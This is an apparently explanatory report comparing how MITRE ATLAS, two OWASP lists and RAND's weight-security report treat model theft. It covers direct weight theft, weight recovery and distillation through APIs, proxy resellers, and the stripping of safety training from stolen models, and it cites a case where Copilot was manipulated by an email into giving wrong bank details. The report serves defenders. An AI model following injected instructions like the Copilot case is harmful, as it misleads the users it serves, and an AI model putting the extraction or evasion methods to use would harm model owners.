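# Model theft in MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists compared with frontier weight-theft catalogs

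## Two ways to take a model, and the documents that list them

Model theft is taking a machine-learning model, or making a working imitation of it, without the right to do so. There are two ways to do it. An attacker can break into the developer's systems, or get help from someone on the staff, and copy the file that holds the model. An attacker can also imitate the model without access to the file, by opening an ordinary customer account, sending the model many queries, and training a second model on the answers until it responds in much the same way.

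Several organisations have published lists of such attacks, but they differ in which attacks they describe in the most detail. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems from an American nonprofit, and its most specific account of how to steal a model is an entry on queries. OWASP, a volunteer community that writes guidance on software security, also covered queries in the most detail when it wrote about the theft of language models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its time. Nearly all of them go through the developer's computers, buildings, suppliers or employees rather than through queries.

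### What each attacker ends up holding

A trained model is a very large mathematical function. Its architecture, *f*, is the structure of that function, which engineers choose before training, and its weights, *θ*, are the numbers set during training. The model turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*). Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

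The weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These figures are from 2024 and the models are old, but the argument depends only on the gap between the two costs.

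Direct theft means copying the files that hold *θ*, whether by intrusion over a network, by physical access to the machines, or through an insider, a person with authorised access who steals the files or helps someone else steal them. The thief then has the model itself, which gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and can run it without a bill or a log of what it is doing. Running the copy still takes hardware and knowledge of the architecture. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is far less information, many more employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. MITRE notes that a full copy also helps with other attacks, since an attacker can use it to prepare and test malicious inputs offline, where the developer is unlikely to notice.

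Most customers use a model through an inference API, which lets them send inputs and receive outputs without holding the weights, *θ*. An attacker who works through the API sees only pairs of inputs and outputs, (*x*, *y*). Query-based extraction means using such pairs to learn about a model or imitate it, and it covers two attacks with different results.

Weight recovery is the attempt to compute some or all of the actual numbers in *θ*. Suppose, for example, that a model has one input and two weights, so that *y* = *wx* + *b*. The query *x* = 0 returns *b*, and the query *x* = 1 returns *w* + *b*, so the attacker can subtract to find *w* and then knows both weights exactly. A large language model has billions of weights in many nested layers, and the attacker usually sees only text, not the numbers behind it, so the same approach may recover only part of *θ*. Any weights it does recover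 are the model's actual weights, as in direct theft.

In distillation, the attacker trains a second model, *g*, with its own weights *φ*, on the target's outputs so that it behaves like the target. MITRE lists three steps: query the API repeatedly, collect the answers into a dataset, and use the answers as labels to train a separate model offline. In symbols, the attacker looks for the *φ* that minimizes the total disagreement between *g*(*x*; *φ*) and the recorded *y* over all the collected pairs. This training does not aim to recover *θ* or move *φ* towards it. The second model may have a different architecture and a fraction of the size, and it may behave quite differently from the target on inputs unlike those in the dataset.

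In version 1.1 of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, OWASP (2023) gave two answers within one entry about how good an imitation of a large language model (LLM) can get. It first warned that vague prompts produce useless answers, that some answers will be false, and that nobody can replicate an LLM completely in this way, so the attacker gets a partial model. It then described a variant in which the attacker has the target write synthetic training data and uses that data to fine-tune an existing foundation model. OWASP wrote that this gets round the limits of ordinary extraction and produces "a functional equivalent". The two statements are compatible only if a functional equivalent can differ from the target in some respects. An attacker who wants a cheap substitute for a particular kind of task may not need a complete match.

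Matching MITRE's and RAND's entries by title would pair two different attacks. MITRE files distillation under "Extract AI Model", while RAND uses "model extraction" for weight recovery and lists "model distillation" separately.

For lost revenue, it does not necessarily matter which attack took place. In MITRE's entry on intellectual property theft, stealing a model from the developer's network and imitating it through the API lead to the same loss, because either way the attacker has unlimited use of the service and no longer pays its owner. RAND was also concerned with national security, where the difference depends on which capabilities the imitation has acquired. A copy of the weights has every capability of the original, including any the thief would not have known to ask for. A distilled model has at most the capabilities that its training data drew out of the original, plus whatever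 the attacker's own starting model could already do.

The defences differ too. Limiting the number of API calls doesn't stop an employee with access to the weights, and a customer can copy a model through queries even if access to the weights is strictly controlled. Detection also differs. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which RAND expected to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, whereas queries are the API's normal traffic. RAND assumed that a commercial model's API has to be online almost all the time, so the developer can't just shut it down.

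### The documents

ATLAS and the two OWASP lists can be called ML-security frameworks, since they cover attacks on machine-learning systems in general, including theft. Weight-theft catalogs, of which RAND's is the best known, list ways to steal a frontier model's weights in order to derive security requirements for the developer.

ATLAS takes its structure from MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real-world observation. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an intrusion, and a technique is a method of achieving it. Version 20 of ATT&CK contains 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In ATLAS, 14 of the 16 tactics refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK.

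Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's assessment, calls ATLAS more focused than ATT&CK and a complement to it. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counted roughly 101 techniques at release 2026.05, or about 170 with their sub-techniques, and warned that the number grows with each release. MITRE writes for people who defend AI systems that are already in use. For example, MITRE (2026) helped produce guidance for rehearsing attacks on such systems as part of its Secure AI project. The first scenarios included prompt injection (malicious instructions in a model's input) against an organisation's chatbot.

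OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* is a draft, labeled release v0.3, with the year 2023 in its entry numbers. OWASP says the list aims to give an overview of the ten main security issues of machine-learning systems. OWASP's other list, for LLM applications, is more finished and has a larger following. Its latest edition was published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

| Document | Publisher | Edition | Intended reader | Unit of listing | Scope |
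|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | Release 2026.07 | Defenders of AI-enabled systems | Technique, under one or more tactics | Attacks on predictive, generative and agentic AI |
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | OWASP | Draft v0.3 (2023 numbering) | Left to the project's charter | Security issue, ten in all | Machine-learning systems of any kind |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | 2026 | Developers, architects, security teams and their chiefs | Risk, ten in rank order | Applications that run on large language models |
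| Securing AI Model Weights | RAND | 2024 | Security teams at frontier developers; policymakers | Attack vector, 38 in nine categories | Theft, copying or mimicry of frontier weights |

The column for the unit of listing shows why the documents can't be compared by counting entries. RAND lists attack vectors, which are actions that directly advance an attacker towards the weights. OWASP lists whole classes of risk, each with examples and remedies. In 2023, OWASP therefore needed only one sentence to cover an attacker who exploits a weakness in a company's infrastructure to get into its store of models. RAND covered roughly the same ground with fifteen vectors in four categories. The vectors include unpatched software, cracked passwords, backdoors in the access control system and forgotten extra copies of the data. The difference in number reflects how finely each document divides the subject.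 It shows that RAND had more to say about break-ins, but not how likely either organisation thought they were.

A top-ten list also has room for only ten threats. According to OWASP, contributors to its first list for LLMs wrote up 43 threats and voted to narrow them to ten, so a threat could be left out without anyone having shown it to be harmless. Model theft was tenth in that edition. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records that the 2025 edition dropped it, and it is not among the ten 2026 headings reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A list can still cover a subject under another heading.

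### Where the detail lies

MITRE and OWASP describe model theft through queries in most detail, while RAND concentrates on attacks on the developer's systems and staff. This difference probably doesn't come from either side being unaware of the other's subject. RAND clearly knew MITRE's work, since it lists both ATT&CK and ATLAS among its sources. It explains that it decided against their structure because its goals were too different and it wanted to go deeper into the protection of weights. It also left out attacks that are seldom part of weight theft, such as training data poisoning. MITRE maintains the best-known general catalog of network intrusion, so it almost certainly knew that intruders can steal a model by copying its files.

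The contrast is one of emphasis. OWASP's 2023 examples of model theft included a break-in at the model store and a leak by a disgruntled employee, though it gave more space to queries. Its other list puts access to the weights first. The Japanese translation of the entry, *ML05:2023 モデル盗用 (Model Theft)*, defines the attack as gaining access to the model's parameters, and its remedies begin with encryption and access control. ATLAS has a technique for taking files by ordinary network intrusion, although MITRE gives it a single sentence and refers the reader to ATT&CK. RAND's 38 vectors also include weight recovery and distillation.

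A general guide to AI security need not favor one way of taking a model over the other. In an early draft of its AI Exchange, a separate guide to AI threats and controls, OWASP sorted threats by where the attack happens rather than by the damage it does. Model theft therefore appeared in three parts of the overview. The first covered the theft of parameters from a live system, with a network break-in as the example.

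## How MITRE ATLAS records model theft

ATLAS has no single entry for model theft. MITRE sorts attacks by stage, so a single theft can involve separate techniques for getting into a company's network, finding the model, sending it out and harming its owner. The July 2026 release (2026.07) includes edits up to July 31. MITRE had switched ATLAS to monthly releases by May 2026, so later editions may differ in detail.

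### How an entry is built

Each technique has a number, a short description and several labels. Extract AI Model, for example, is AML.T0024.002. T0024 is a broader technique, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, and 002 marks a more specific version of it, called a sub-technique. Techniques are grouped into tactics, such as Exfiltration, which is stealing "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system". MITRE counts models, datasets and the data a model produces in use as artifacts.

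A second label lists the platforms a technique applies to. Three are kinds of AI: predictive models, which classify or score things; generative models, which produce text or images; and agents, which can also act through software tools. The fourth, Enterprise, covers techniques that work against ordinary company systems, such as phishing and the use of stolen passwords.

The maturity label, which MITRE introduced in September 2025, grades the evidence behind a technique's use. The lowest grade, Feasible, means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated and Realized indicate stronger evidence, and seem to match MITRE's distinction between case studies of exercises, in which researchers or a company's own testers carried out the attack, and case studies of real incidents. MITRE later added a filter to separate emerging threats from mature ones.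 The label doesn't measure how often a technique succeeds or how much damage it does.

When a technique has a counterpart in ATT&CK, its entry often gives the ATT&CK number. Valid Accounts, which means logging in with someone else's credentials, corresponds to T1078, so a defender can look up the general version of the attack. Extract AI Model has no ATT&CK number.

### Queries and files

Six entries deal with taking a model or with what follows from taking it.

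| Entry | Number | Platforms | Maturity | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract AI Model | T0024.002 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Realized | Imitating a model from its answers |
| Train Proxy via Replication | T0005.001 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Demonstrated | Imitating a model to prepare another attack |
| AI Artifact Collection | T0035 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Realized | Gathering models and data inside a network |
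| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | T0025 | Enterprise | Realized | Sending stolen files out of a network |
| Full AI Model Access | T0044 | Predictive, generative, agentic | Demonstrated | Knowing a model's architecture and parameters |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | T0048.004 | All four | Realized | The owner's loss |

Extract AI Model is five sentences long. It describes distillation from the first query to the finished imitation, a motive (to avoid paying for each query) and the resulting harm. In Exfiltration via Cyber Means, MITRE writes only one sentence, that attackers may take AI artifacts or other information "via traditional cyber means", and then refers readers to ATT&CK. The entry doesn't mention where companies keep their models or how anyone would get such large files out. MITRE created both entries on the same day in May 2021, so their age doesn't explain the difference in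 detail.

The reference to ATT&CK is also broad. It leads to the whole Exfiltration tactic rather than a particular technique, although the Enterprise part of ATT&CK had 479 sub-techniques by MITRE's count in October 2026. ATLAS's own description of the tactic adds a little detail. It says that thieves typically send data out over the channel they already use to control the compromised machines, or over a separate one, and that they may limit the size of the transmission. Such a limit matters for a frontier model because at 10 gigabytes a day, for example, a one-terabyte file would take 100 days to send.

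ATLAS lists three sub-techniques under Exfiltration via AI Inference API and none under Exfiltration via Cyber Means, but only one of the three, Extract AI Model, covers theft of the model itself. The other two concern training data. In Infer Training Data Membership, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. In Invert AI Model, an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from the confidence scores that a model returns. MITRE labels both Feasible. The entry for Extract AI Model omits how many queries an attacker needs and how good the imitation will be, and ATLAS has no technique for weight recovery.

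Train Proxy via Replication repeats the central sentences of Extract AI Model almost word for word, but here the attacker wants a stand-in to practise on, for example to find inputs that will get past the real model. MITRE labels Train Proxy via Replication "Demonstrated" and Extract AI Model "Realized", although the procedure is the same. One possible reason is that attackers are known to have imitated models for commercial gain, while the evidence for imitation as a preparatory step comes from researchers. The entries list no references that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

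The most concrete account of large-scale distillation is the AI Service Proxies entry, which MITRE added in March 2026. Some businesses resell access to frontier models, and an attacker can send queries through them instead of opening accounts directly. The reseller spreads the traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms and mixes it with other customers' queries, which makes a distillation campaign hard to detect and block. MITRE cites Anthropic for this and labels the technique Realized.

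Some resellers steal the access they sell. In a case study called LLM Jacking, the security company Sysdig found that attackers had used stolen credentials to reach language models in other people's cloud accounts. They set up a server through which criminals could use the models. Sysdig estimated that unauthorised use of a single Claude 2.x model could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. The attackers did not steal the models themselves, but MITRE connects this crime to model theft because stolen access can end up in a proxy service, which can support distillation.

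### What the thief does with the model

In its Full AI Model Access entry, MITRE presents a stolen model mainly as a tool for attacking the original. The attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and output categories.

A classifier such as a spam filter shows the advantage most clearly. Suppose the filter correctly marks an input *x* as spam, and the attacker wants a small change, *δ*, such that the filter accepts *x* + *δ*. With the weights, *θ*, the attacker can calculate how each part of the input affects the output *f*(*x*; *θ*) and change the parts that matter most. MITRE calls this white-box optimization and considers it the most effective method against the target. An attacker with only API access has to search for *δ* by sending queries, which the owner may be monitoring. This generally works less well and takes more queries. A third method is to find *δ* using full access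 to an imitation of the model and then try it on the original, which works if the two models are similar enough.

This account fits predictive models better than language models. MITRE lists Full AI Model Access under all three kinds of AI, but one of the two uses it names for a stolen copy, Craft Adversarial Data, applies only to predictive AI. The more important use of a stolen language model appears outside the theft entries, under LLM Jailbreak, which is about getting a model to ignore its safety training. MITRE explains that someone with full access to a model can retrain it to refuse fewer requests, edit its weights, or remove safety mechanisms around it. MITRE mentions both models with public weights and cases where an attacker "gains full access to the target model".

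MITRE describes the harm from AI Intellectual Property Theft even more narrowly. It lists the theft as one of five kinds of External Harms, alongside financial, reputational, societal and user harm. It describes economic harm to the victim organisation, including lost API fees and the cost of collecting and annotating training data, but does not mention harm to anyone outside the company.

MITRE does make that connection in a case study. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, such as fake news and spam. Before OpenAI released it, researchers at Brown University built their own version from OpenAI's published information and open-source material. MITRE concludes that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same and used the model to cause harm. The researchers didn't steal anything, but the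 concern applies equally to a stolen model.

### Getting to the files

Tracing the theft of weights through ATLAS means combining entries on intrusion in general. An attacker might start by stealing an engineer's session cookie, the data a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. If the attacker loads the cookie into another browser, the website treats the attacker as the engineer. MITRE notes that this can get past some multi-factor authentication, because the engineer has already completed it. The attacker then moves towards the model registry, where the company keeps its trained models, looks for something worth taking, gathers the files and sends them out. ATLAS covers each of these steps in a separate entry, and most of the entries also apply to attacks with other goals.

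MITRE has expanded the middle of this route. In October 2025, it added Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one system to another after getting in. In the description, MITRE lists model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines as possible targets, and mentions AI agents, which commonly have more permissions than a standard user account. In the same month, it added techniques for extracting passwords from a compromised machine and for logging in with stolen tokens. In January 2026, it added Escape to Host, in which an attacker breaks out of an isolated software environment and reaches the machine underneath. Older entries cover passwords left in unprotected files.

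These additions make ATLAS more useful to a company that fears a break-in, but few of them are specifically about weights. The entry on extracting passwords, for instance, lists AI agents, language models and inference APIs as the attacker's next targets before it mentions developers' tools and data sources. In the more specific entry on impersonation, MITRE warns that attackers who pose as a trusted person may be after model repositories and container registries, from which companies deploy their software.

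Attackers can also get in through the supply chain, which MITRE covers under AI Supply Chain Compromise. The technique includes malicious software, data, models, container images and tools for agents. In one incident in December 2022, an unknown attacker uploaded a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular library for building models. For several days, people who installed the pre-release version of PyTorch on Linux got the malicious package instead of the real component, and it exposed sensitive information on their machines. MITRE also has a sub-technique for hardware, with the maturity label Feasible, but it consists of one sentence on interference with the hardware supply chain and another on the kinds of chip that AI models run on.

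The entry Physical Environment Access covers the places where a model's input data come from, although its title could suggest break-ins. If a model depends on a camera, an attacker can influence the model by changing what the camera sees, without touching the computer that runs it. MITRE lists stickers, printed patterns, disguises and laser pointers among the equipment for such attacks. Release 2026.07 has no technique for entering a data centre and copying or removing a storage device.

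ATLAS also has no technique for theft by an insider. Valid Accounts describes an attacker who has obtained credentials to an existing account, and Phishing and Impersonation describe ways to trick an employee. None of them covers an employee who cooperates willingly. The "insider" in the title of one case study is Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, which researchers manipulated with an email so that it would give a user the wrong bank details for a payment.

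Attackers can obtain some models without breaking in. MITRE's entry Acquire Public AI Artifacts describes attackers who search public storage and code repositories for files connected to the victim, which may include parts of the model the victim uses. Search Application Repositories extends this to app stores. A company that puts a model inside a phone app gives every customer the file, even if it never meant them to extract it.

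### The case studies

ATLAS illustrates its techniques with case studies, numbered from CS0000. According to MITRE's summaries of the first 31, researchers imitated a target model in two cases. Two summaries show that researchers could have copied a private model out of its owner's systems, but none clearly describes anyone doing so.

The better documented imitation is an attack on machine translation. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the public interfaces of services such as Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran Translate to build its own model. According to MITRE, the model translated nearly as well as the commercial systems. The group then used it to find inputs that would cause mistakes and tried them on the originals. On the Google and Systran websites, these inputs changed chosen words, produced vulgar translations and made whole sentences disappear. The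 case therefore covers both reasons for imitating a model, because the group obtained a substitute for a commercial service and used it to attack that service.

In the other imitation case, researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of ProofPoint's email filter and used it to learn how to write malicious emails that the real filter would score favorably. The summary doesn't explain how they trained the copy, so this case is weaker evidence about queries than the translation case.

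The security company Trend Micro searched the internet for container registries, which store programs packaged with everything they need to run, sometimes including AI models. It found more than 8,000 private registries that their owners had exposed by mistake. They held more than 1,000 different AI models that anyone could have downloaded without a password. About 70 percent of the registries also let outsiders upload files, so an attacker could have replaced a model as well as copied it. MITRE treats this as an exposure of intellectual property to direct theft, but doesn't report that anyone stole a model.

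In the other case of direct access, a security researcher set up accounts in the names of real organisations on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Employees took the accounts for official ones and asked to join. He then had full access to any models they uploaded, without breaking into the organisations' own systems. He demonstrated a different attack from model theft, hiding malware in a model and using it to get into the victim's network.

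Two further cases are hard to classify. In a test of one of its internal cloud services, Microsoft's own team logged in with a valid account and took out data, but MITRE's summary doesn't specify whether the data included a model. In the incident known as ShadowRay, attackers spent at least seven months exploiting exposed clusters running Ray, a program that distributes AI work over many machines. MITRE writes that such attackers can "steal valuable information" but doesn't name a model.

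Given these cases, the label Realized on Exfiltration via Cyber Means doesn't establish that a real theft of model weights took place, though it is compatible with one. The technique covers AI artifacts and "other information", so the theft of a dataset or a password file would also count.

### Mitigations

Release 2026.07 contains 37 mitigations. Going by MITRE's descriptions, eight of them bear most directly on the theft or rebuilding of a model.

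| Mitigation | Advice | Relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI Output Obfuscation | Return fewer and less precise scores | Query-based extraction |
| Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate | Cap requests over short and long periods | Query-based extraction |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | Verify users' identities and monitor queries | Query-based extraction |
| AI Telemetry Logging | Keep records of inputs and outputs | Query-based extraction |
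| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Restrict access to registries and production models | Direct theft |
| Encrypt Sensitive Information | Encrypt models | Direct theft |
| AI Model Distribution Methods | Run models in the cloud rather than on customers' devices | Direct theft |
| Limit Model Artifact Release | Don't publish architectures or saved versions of production models | Direct theft and rebuilding |

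Output obfuscation gives an imitator less to learn from. If a spam filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", each answer carries at most one bit of information. If it returns a score between 0 and 1 with four decimal places, there are 10,001 possible answers, and each can carry up to about 13 bits. MITRE therefore advises companies to withhold or round off anything the application doesn't need. But the mitigation is for predictive AI only, while Extract AI Model also applies to generative models and agents. The developer of a language model can hide the probabilities behind each word but not the text itself, which the customer pays for and the imitator trains on. ATLAS's long entry on guardrails for generative AI covers harmful content, leaked secrets and unsafe tool use, but doesn't mention imitation.

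Query limits apply to every kind of model, though an attacker with many accounts can get around them. If an imitator needs a million answers and the service allows 1,000 queries per account per day, one account would take 1,000 days, but 100 accounts would take only ten. MITRE therefore advises companies to watch for distributed requests, rotating accounts and stolen credentials. It also warns that limits may not stop attacks that need few queries. The proxy services in ATLAS are a particular problem for query limits because they spread queries across many accounts.

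The advice against direct theft is brief. The entry for Encrypt Sensitive Information is one sentence with a link to ATT&CK, and the entry on access at rest is two sentences. The second entry recommends limiting internal access to production models, which would also make theft by an employee harder, though ATLAS has no technique for that attack.

D3FEND, MITRE's other catalog of defences, doesn't yet fill the gaps. It connects attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects that both involve, such as files or network traffic. The D3FEND page for *Extract AI Model* has no such objects, only an invitation to contribute some. The pages for *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* and *AI Intellectual Property Theft* list none either, so a defender who starts from any of these three pages won't find a countermeasure there.

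## How the OWASP lists record model theft

An OWASP top-ten list selects and ranks risks for people who build and run software. OWASP designs the lists to help developers, data scientists and security professionals decide what to deal with first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Each OWASP entry covers a whole risk, whereas ATLAS splits a theft into steps.

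Two of the OWASP lists have had an entry called Model Theft: the 2023 draft of the machine-learning list and the first list for language models. OWASP removed the entry from the language-model list in the next edition and moved part of its content elsewhere.

### ML05:2023 Model Theft

OWASP wrote the machine-learning list mainly for developers, application security experts, and the engineers who build and operate machine-learning systems. It covers poor security habits in their daily work as well as deliberate attacks. Its fifth entry, ML05:2023, defines model theft in one sentence as an attacker gaining access to the model's parameters, which excludes distillation.

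The only scenario is industrial espionage, in which someone working for a competitor reverse engineers a company's model, either by disassembling the binary code or by accessing the training data and the algorithm. Disassembling means turning a finished program back into readable instructions, so the attacker must already have the program, perhaps because the company sells software that contains the model. Using the training data doesn't fit OWASP's definition. An attacker who retrains a model from stolen data doesn't need the original parameters and would probably end up with different ones, since training usually starts from random numbers.

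OWASP gives each entry a set of risk scores, apparently out of five. Model theft gets 4 for exploitability and 3 for detectability, both of which OWASP labels moderate, and 4 for "Technical". Two further scores, 4 and 3, rate how specific the attack is to machine-learning applications and to machine-learning operations. The exploitability scores imply that stealing a model is harder than a supply-chain attack (5) and easier than poisoning the training data (3). The scores support little beyond such comparisons, because OWASP warns that they are a sample for the scenario and that a real assessment depends on the system. The Technical score is also ambiguous. It is in the impact column, but OWASP's entry on manipulated inputs explains its Technical score of 5 as the technical knowledge the attacker needs.

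OWASP suggests seven countermeasures, only some of which would keep a thief out. It recommends that companies encrypt the model's code, training data and other sensitive information, and control access strictly, for example with two-factor authentication. It also recommends obfuscating the code to make it harder to reverse engineer, and monitoring how people use the model, which may reveal an attempted theft in progress.

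The remaining measures help only after a theft. A watermark in the code and training data can make a stolen model traceable to its source, and patents or trade secrets give the owner a basis for legal action. Both work best against a competitor who sells the stolen model openly, because a thief who runs it in private leaves little for the owner to find. OWASP also recommends regular backups so that the company can recover the model after a theft. This advice is odd because copying a file leaves the original in place, and every backup is another copy to guard.

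ML05 doesn't cover imitation through queries, though monitoring could catch some of it. The nearest case is in ML03:2023, on model inversion. An advertiser trains its own bot detector and uses it to work out how an advertising platform's detector makes predictions, so that the advertiser's bots can pass as people. The purpose is evasion, as in ATLAS's Train Proxy via Replication. OWASP doesn't specify whether the advertiser trained its detector on the platform's outputs, so the case may not involve imitation.

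### LLM10: Model Theft (2023)

The definition for language models was much wider. OWASP's *LLM10* covered models that attackers compromise, copy or physically steal, and weights extracted "to create a functional equivalent". The attackers it listed included advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups, often working for states, that stay inside a victim's network for a long time. The harms it listed were nearly all commercial: lost money, reputation and competitive advantage, and unauthorised use of the model. It also listed the risk that a thief might access sensitive information inside the model. It did not cover the harm a thief could do to other people with a dangerous model.

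Two of the six examples are direct theft. In one, an attacker breaks into the model repository through a badly configured network or application. The other is a leak by a disgruntled employee.

Three more are forms of distillation. The attacker may collect enough answers to carefully written prompts to build a "shadow model", fine-tune another model on answers about one topic, or have the target write synthetic training data. OWASP took the synthetic-data method from research in which one language model helped train another. It noted that the researchers weren't attacking anyone, but that an attacker could use the same method on a proprietary model with a public API.

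The remaining example is a side-channel attack, which normally means learning a secret from the by-products of a computation, such as its running time or power use. OWASP describes an attacker who gets past the model's input filters and then copies its weights and architecture to a remote machine. That is a different kind of attack, or at least an incomplete description, because getting past a filter changes which requests reach the model, and OWASP doesn't explain how that would release the weights.

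OWASP's remedies hint at what it had in mind. It advised companies to guard against prompt injection and to restrict the model's access to networks, internal services and APIs. A model that can open files and send data might follow an attacker's instructions and pass on information that its operator wanted to keep private. This would put the weights at risk only if the model could reach the files that hold them.

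OWASP's five attack scenarios mostly repeat the examples but add some consequences. The intruder uses the stolen model to launch a competing service or to extract sensitive information. The employee's leak also helps people who have no use for the model itself by giving them knowledge for "gray box" attacks, in which the attacker knows part of how the target works. One scenario, in which a security failure in the supply chain leaks proprietary information about the model, has no matching example. Physical theft has neither an example nor a scenario. OWASP mentions physical security once more, at the end of a countermeasure about training models to help detect extraction queries.

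Most of the examples concern attacks through the model, but the nine countermeasures lean towards the place where a company keeps it. Four of them protect the repository and the systems around it:

- Strong authentication, with each user getting only the access they need.
- A central registry of the models in production.
- Regular checks of the access logs.
- An automated process for deploying models, with approval steps.

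OWASP recommended countering query attacks with rate limits, filters and tools that detect extraction. It also recommended watermarking, as in ML05. Some of the remedies don't fit the attacks well. OWASP considered access control particularly relevant to the break-in, the disgruntled employee and the shadow model, but someone who builds a shadow model through the API does not access the repository.

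### What moved in 2025

In the 2025 edition, OWASP gave tenth place to a new heading, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which concerns applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. Four of its seven examples are about overload or cost. In a "denial of wallet" attack, for instance, someone sends so many requests to a pay-per-use service that the bill threatens to ruin the provider. The other three examples came from the old entry on theft. The 2025 edition also dropped the title Model Denial of Service, which was a separate entry for overload in the 2023 list.

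| Form of theft in the 2023 entry | Treatment in Unbounded Consumption (2025) |
|---|---|
| Break-in at the model repository | No longer an example; the access controls remain |
| Leak by a disgruntled employee | No longer an example; a remark about insiders remains |
| Leak through the supply chain | Absent |
| Physical theft | Absent |
| Imitation from collected answers | Kept, with fewer warnings about its limits |
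| Imitation from synthetic training data | Kept, with an added scenario |
| Side-channel attack | Kept, with its scenario |

OWASP gave no explicit reason for dropping the entry. It came closest in the new entry, which groups attacks that disrupt a service, drain its owner's money or clone a model's behaviour. OWASP wrote that these "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability", which would explain most of the selection. An intruder who copies a file from the repository doesn't need to run the model, nor does an employee who leaks it, so neither theft belongs under a heading about excessive use. OWASP may have left them out for this reason, without deciding that they had become less dangerous. The supply-chain leak isn't obviously covered elsewhere in the list. OWASP's summary of the 2025 entry on supply chains is about the integrity of data, models and platforms, which suggests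 tampering rather than copying.

The grouping only partly suits distillation. Denial of wallet harms the owner by running up the bill, so limiting use addresses it directly. Someone distilling a model may look like a good customer, paying full price for every answer and staying within the quota. The harm comes later, when they train their own model on the answers. The two attacks look alike to a business that rents its model from another company and offers a free chatbot, since it pays for the imitator's queries and has no weights to lose. The side-channel attack fits even less well, because nothing in OWASP's description of it requires heavy use.

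The remedies changed less than the examples. In 2025, OWASP added advice, absent from the 2023 entry, to withhold or obscure the logits and logprobs that some APIs return along with the text. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token, and logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities calculated from those scores. OWASP's 2025 references include *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a paper on weight recovery that may have prompted the new advice.

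Three of the fifteen remedies still protect stored models: access controls for repositories and training environments, the central registry, and the automated deployment process. All three are carried over from 2023 with little change. OWASP also kept a remark that restricting the model's network access covers "insider risks and threats", although none of the 2025 examples involves an insider. The entry no longer describes anyone trying to break into a model repository. The reference list partly makes up for this by including RAND's report and an article on how Meta's language model LLaMA leaked.

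### The 2026 edition

OWASP published the current edition at the start of August 2026. It kept all ten categories, as Real Python records, but reordered eight and renamed one. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an assessment for the internet company Akamai, Meiri (2026) also found that the edition largely preserves the earlier set of risks.

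Model theft still has no heading of its own. OWASP doesn't mention it in the short description on the edition's page or in the September press release promoting the list (OWASP, 2026). The published summaries of Unbounded Consumption don't mention it either. These omissions are weak evidence about the entry itself, because a summary can easily leave out three examples.

There is better evidence that OWASP changed the entry's main subject. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide that quotes the new text, reports that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry. An attacker spends almost nothing and uses crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows to trigger computation that is expensive for the provider. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* gives the example of an agent that turns one request into dozens of further calls. Limiting the number of requests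 doesn't control the cost in such a case, so OWASP recommends controls that count tokens, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents.

These measures would also hinder an imitator who needs many answers. But distillation fits the new framing even less well than the old one, because an imitator who buys answers at the normal price pays for the computation. The imitator gains the difference between the price of the answers and the cost of developing the model. If the imitator uses stolen credentials, however, the account holder pays for the queries, as in the LLM Jacking case in ATLAS.

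OWASP changed its ranking method, so the higher rank doesn't show that it now takes model theft more seriously. For the first time, it combined its contributors' vote, weighted at three-quarters, with a record of incidents, weighted at one-quarter. Invicti counts 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first under this method, although on the incident record alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies defending against prompt injection hard enough to keep successful attacks out of the databases.

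The incident record would be a poor guide to model theft. Vulnerability databases mainly record software flaws. An employee who copies weights with valid access, or a customer who distils a model through a paid account, may not exploit any flaw. Few such thefts are likely to appear in the data, however many there are.

According to HackerDNA, OWASP's 2026 entry on sensitive information cites a November 2023 attack that extracted training data from gpt-3.5-turbo through queries. Prompts with repeated tokens made the model produce more than 10,000 different memorised training examples, for about $200 in API fees. The attackers took data that the model had learned, which is different from copying or imitating the model.

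The edition's declared scope is also narrower than its title might suggest. According to Invicti, OWASP drew a boundary for the first time between this list, which covers a model as a component of an application, and a separate list, first published in December 2025, which covers agents that act through tools. Neither list clearly covers the storage where a developer keeps its weights. OWASP added an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK.

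### The AI Exchange

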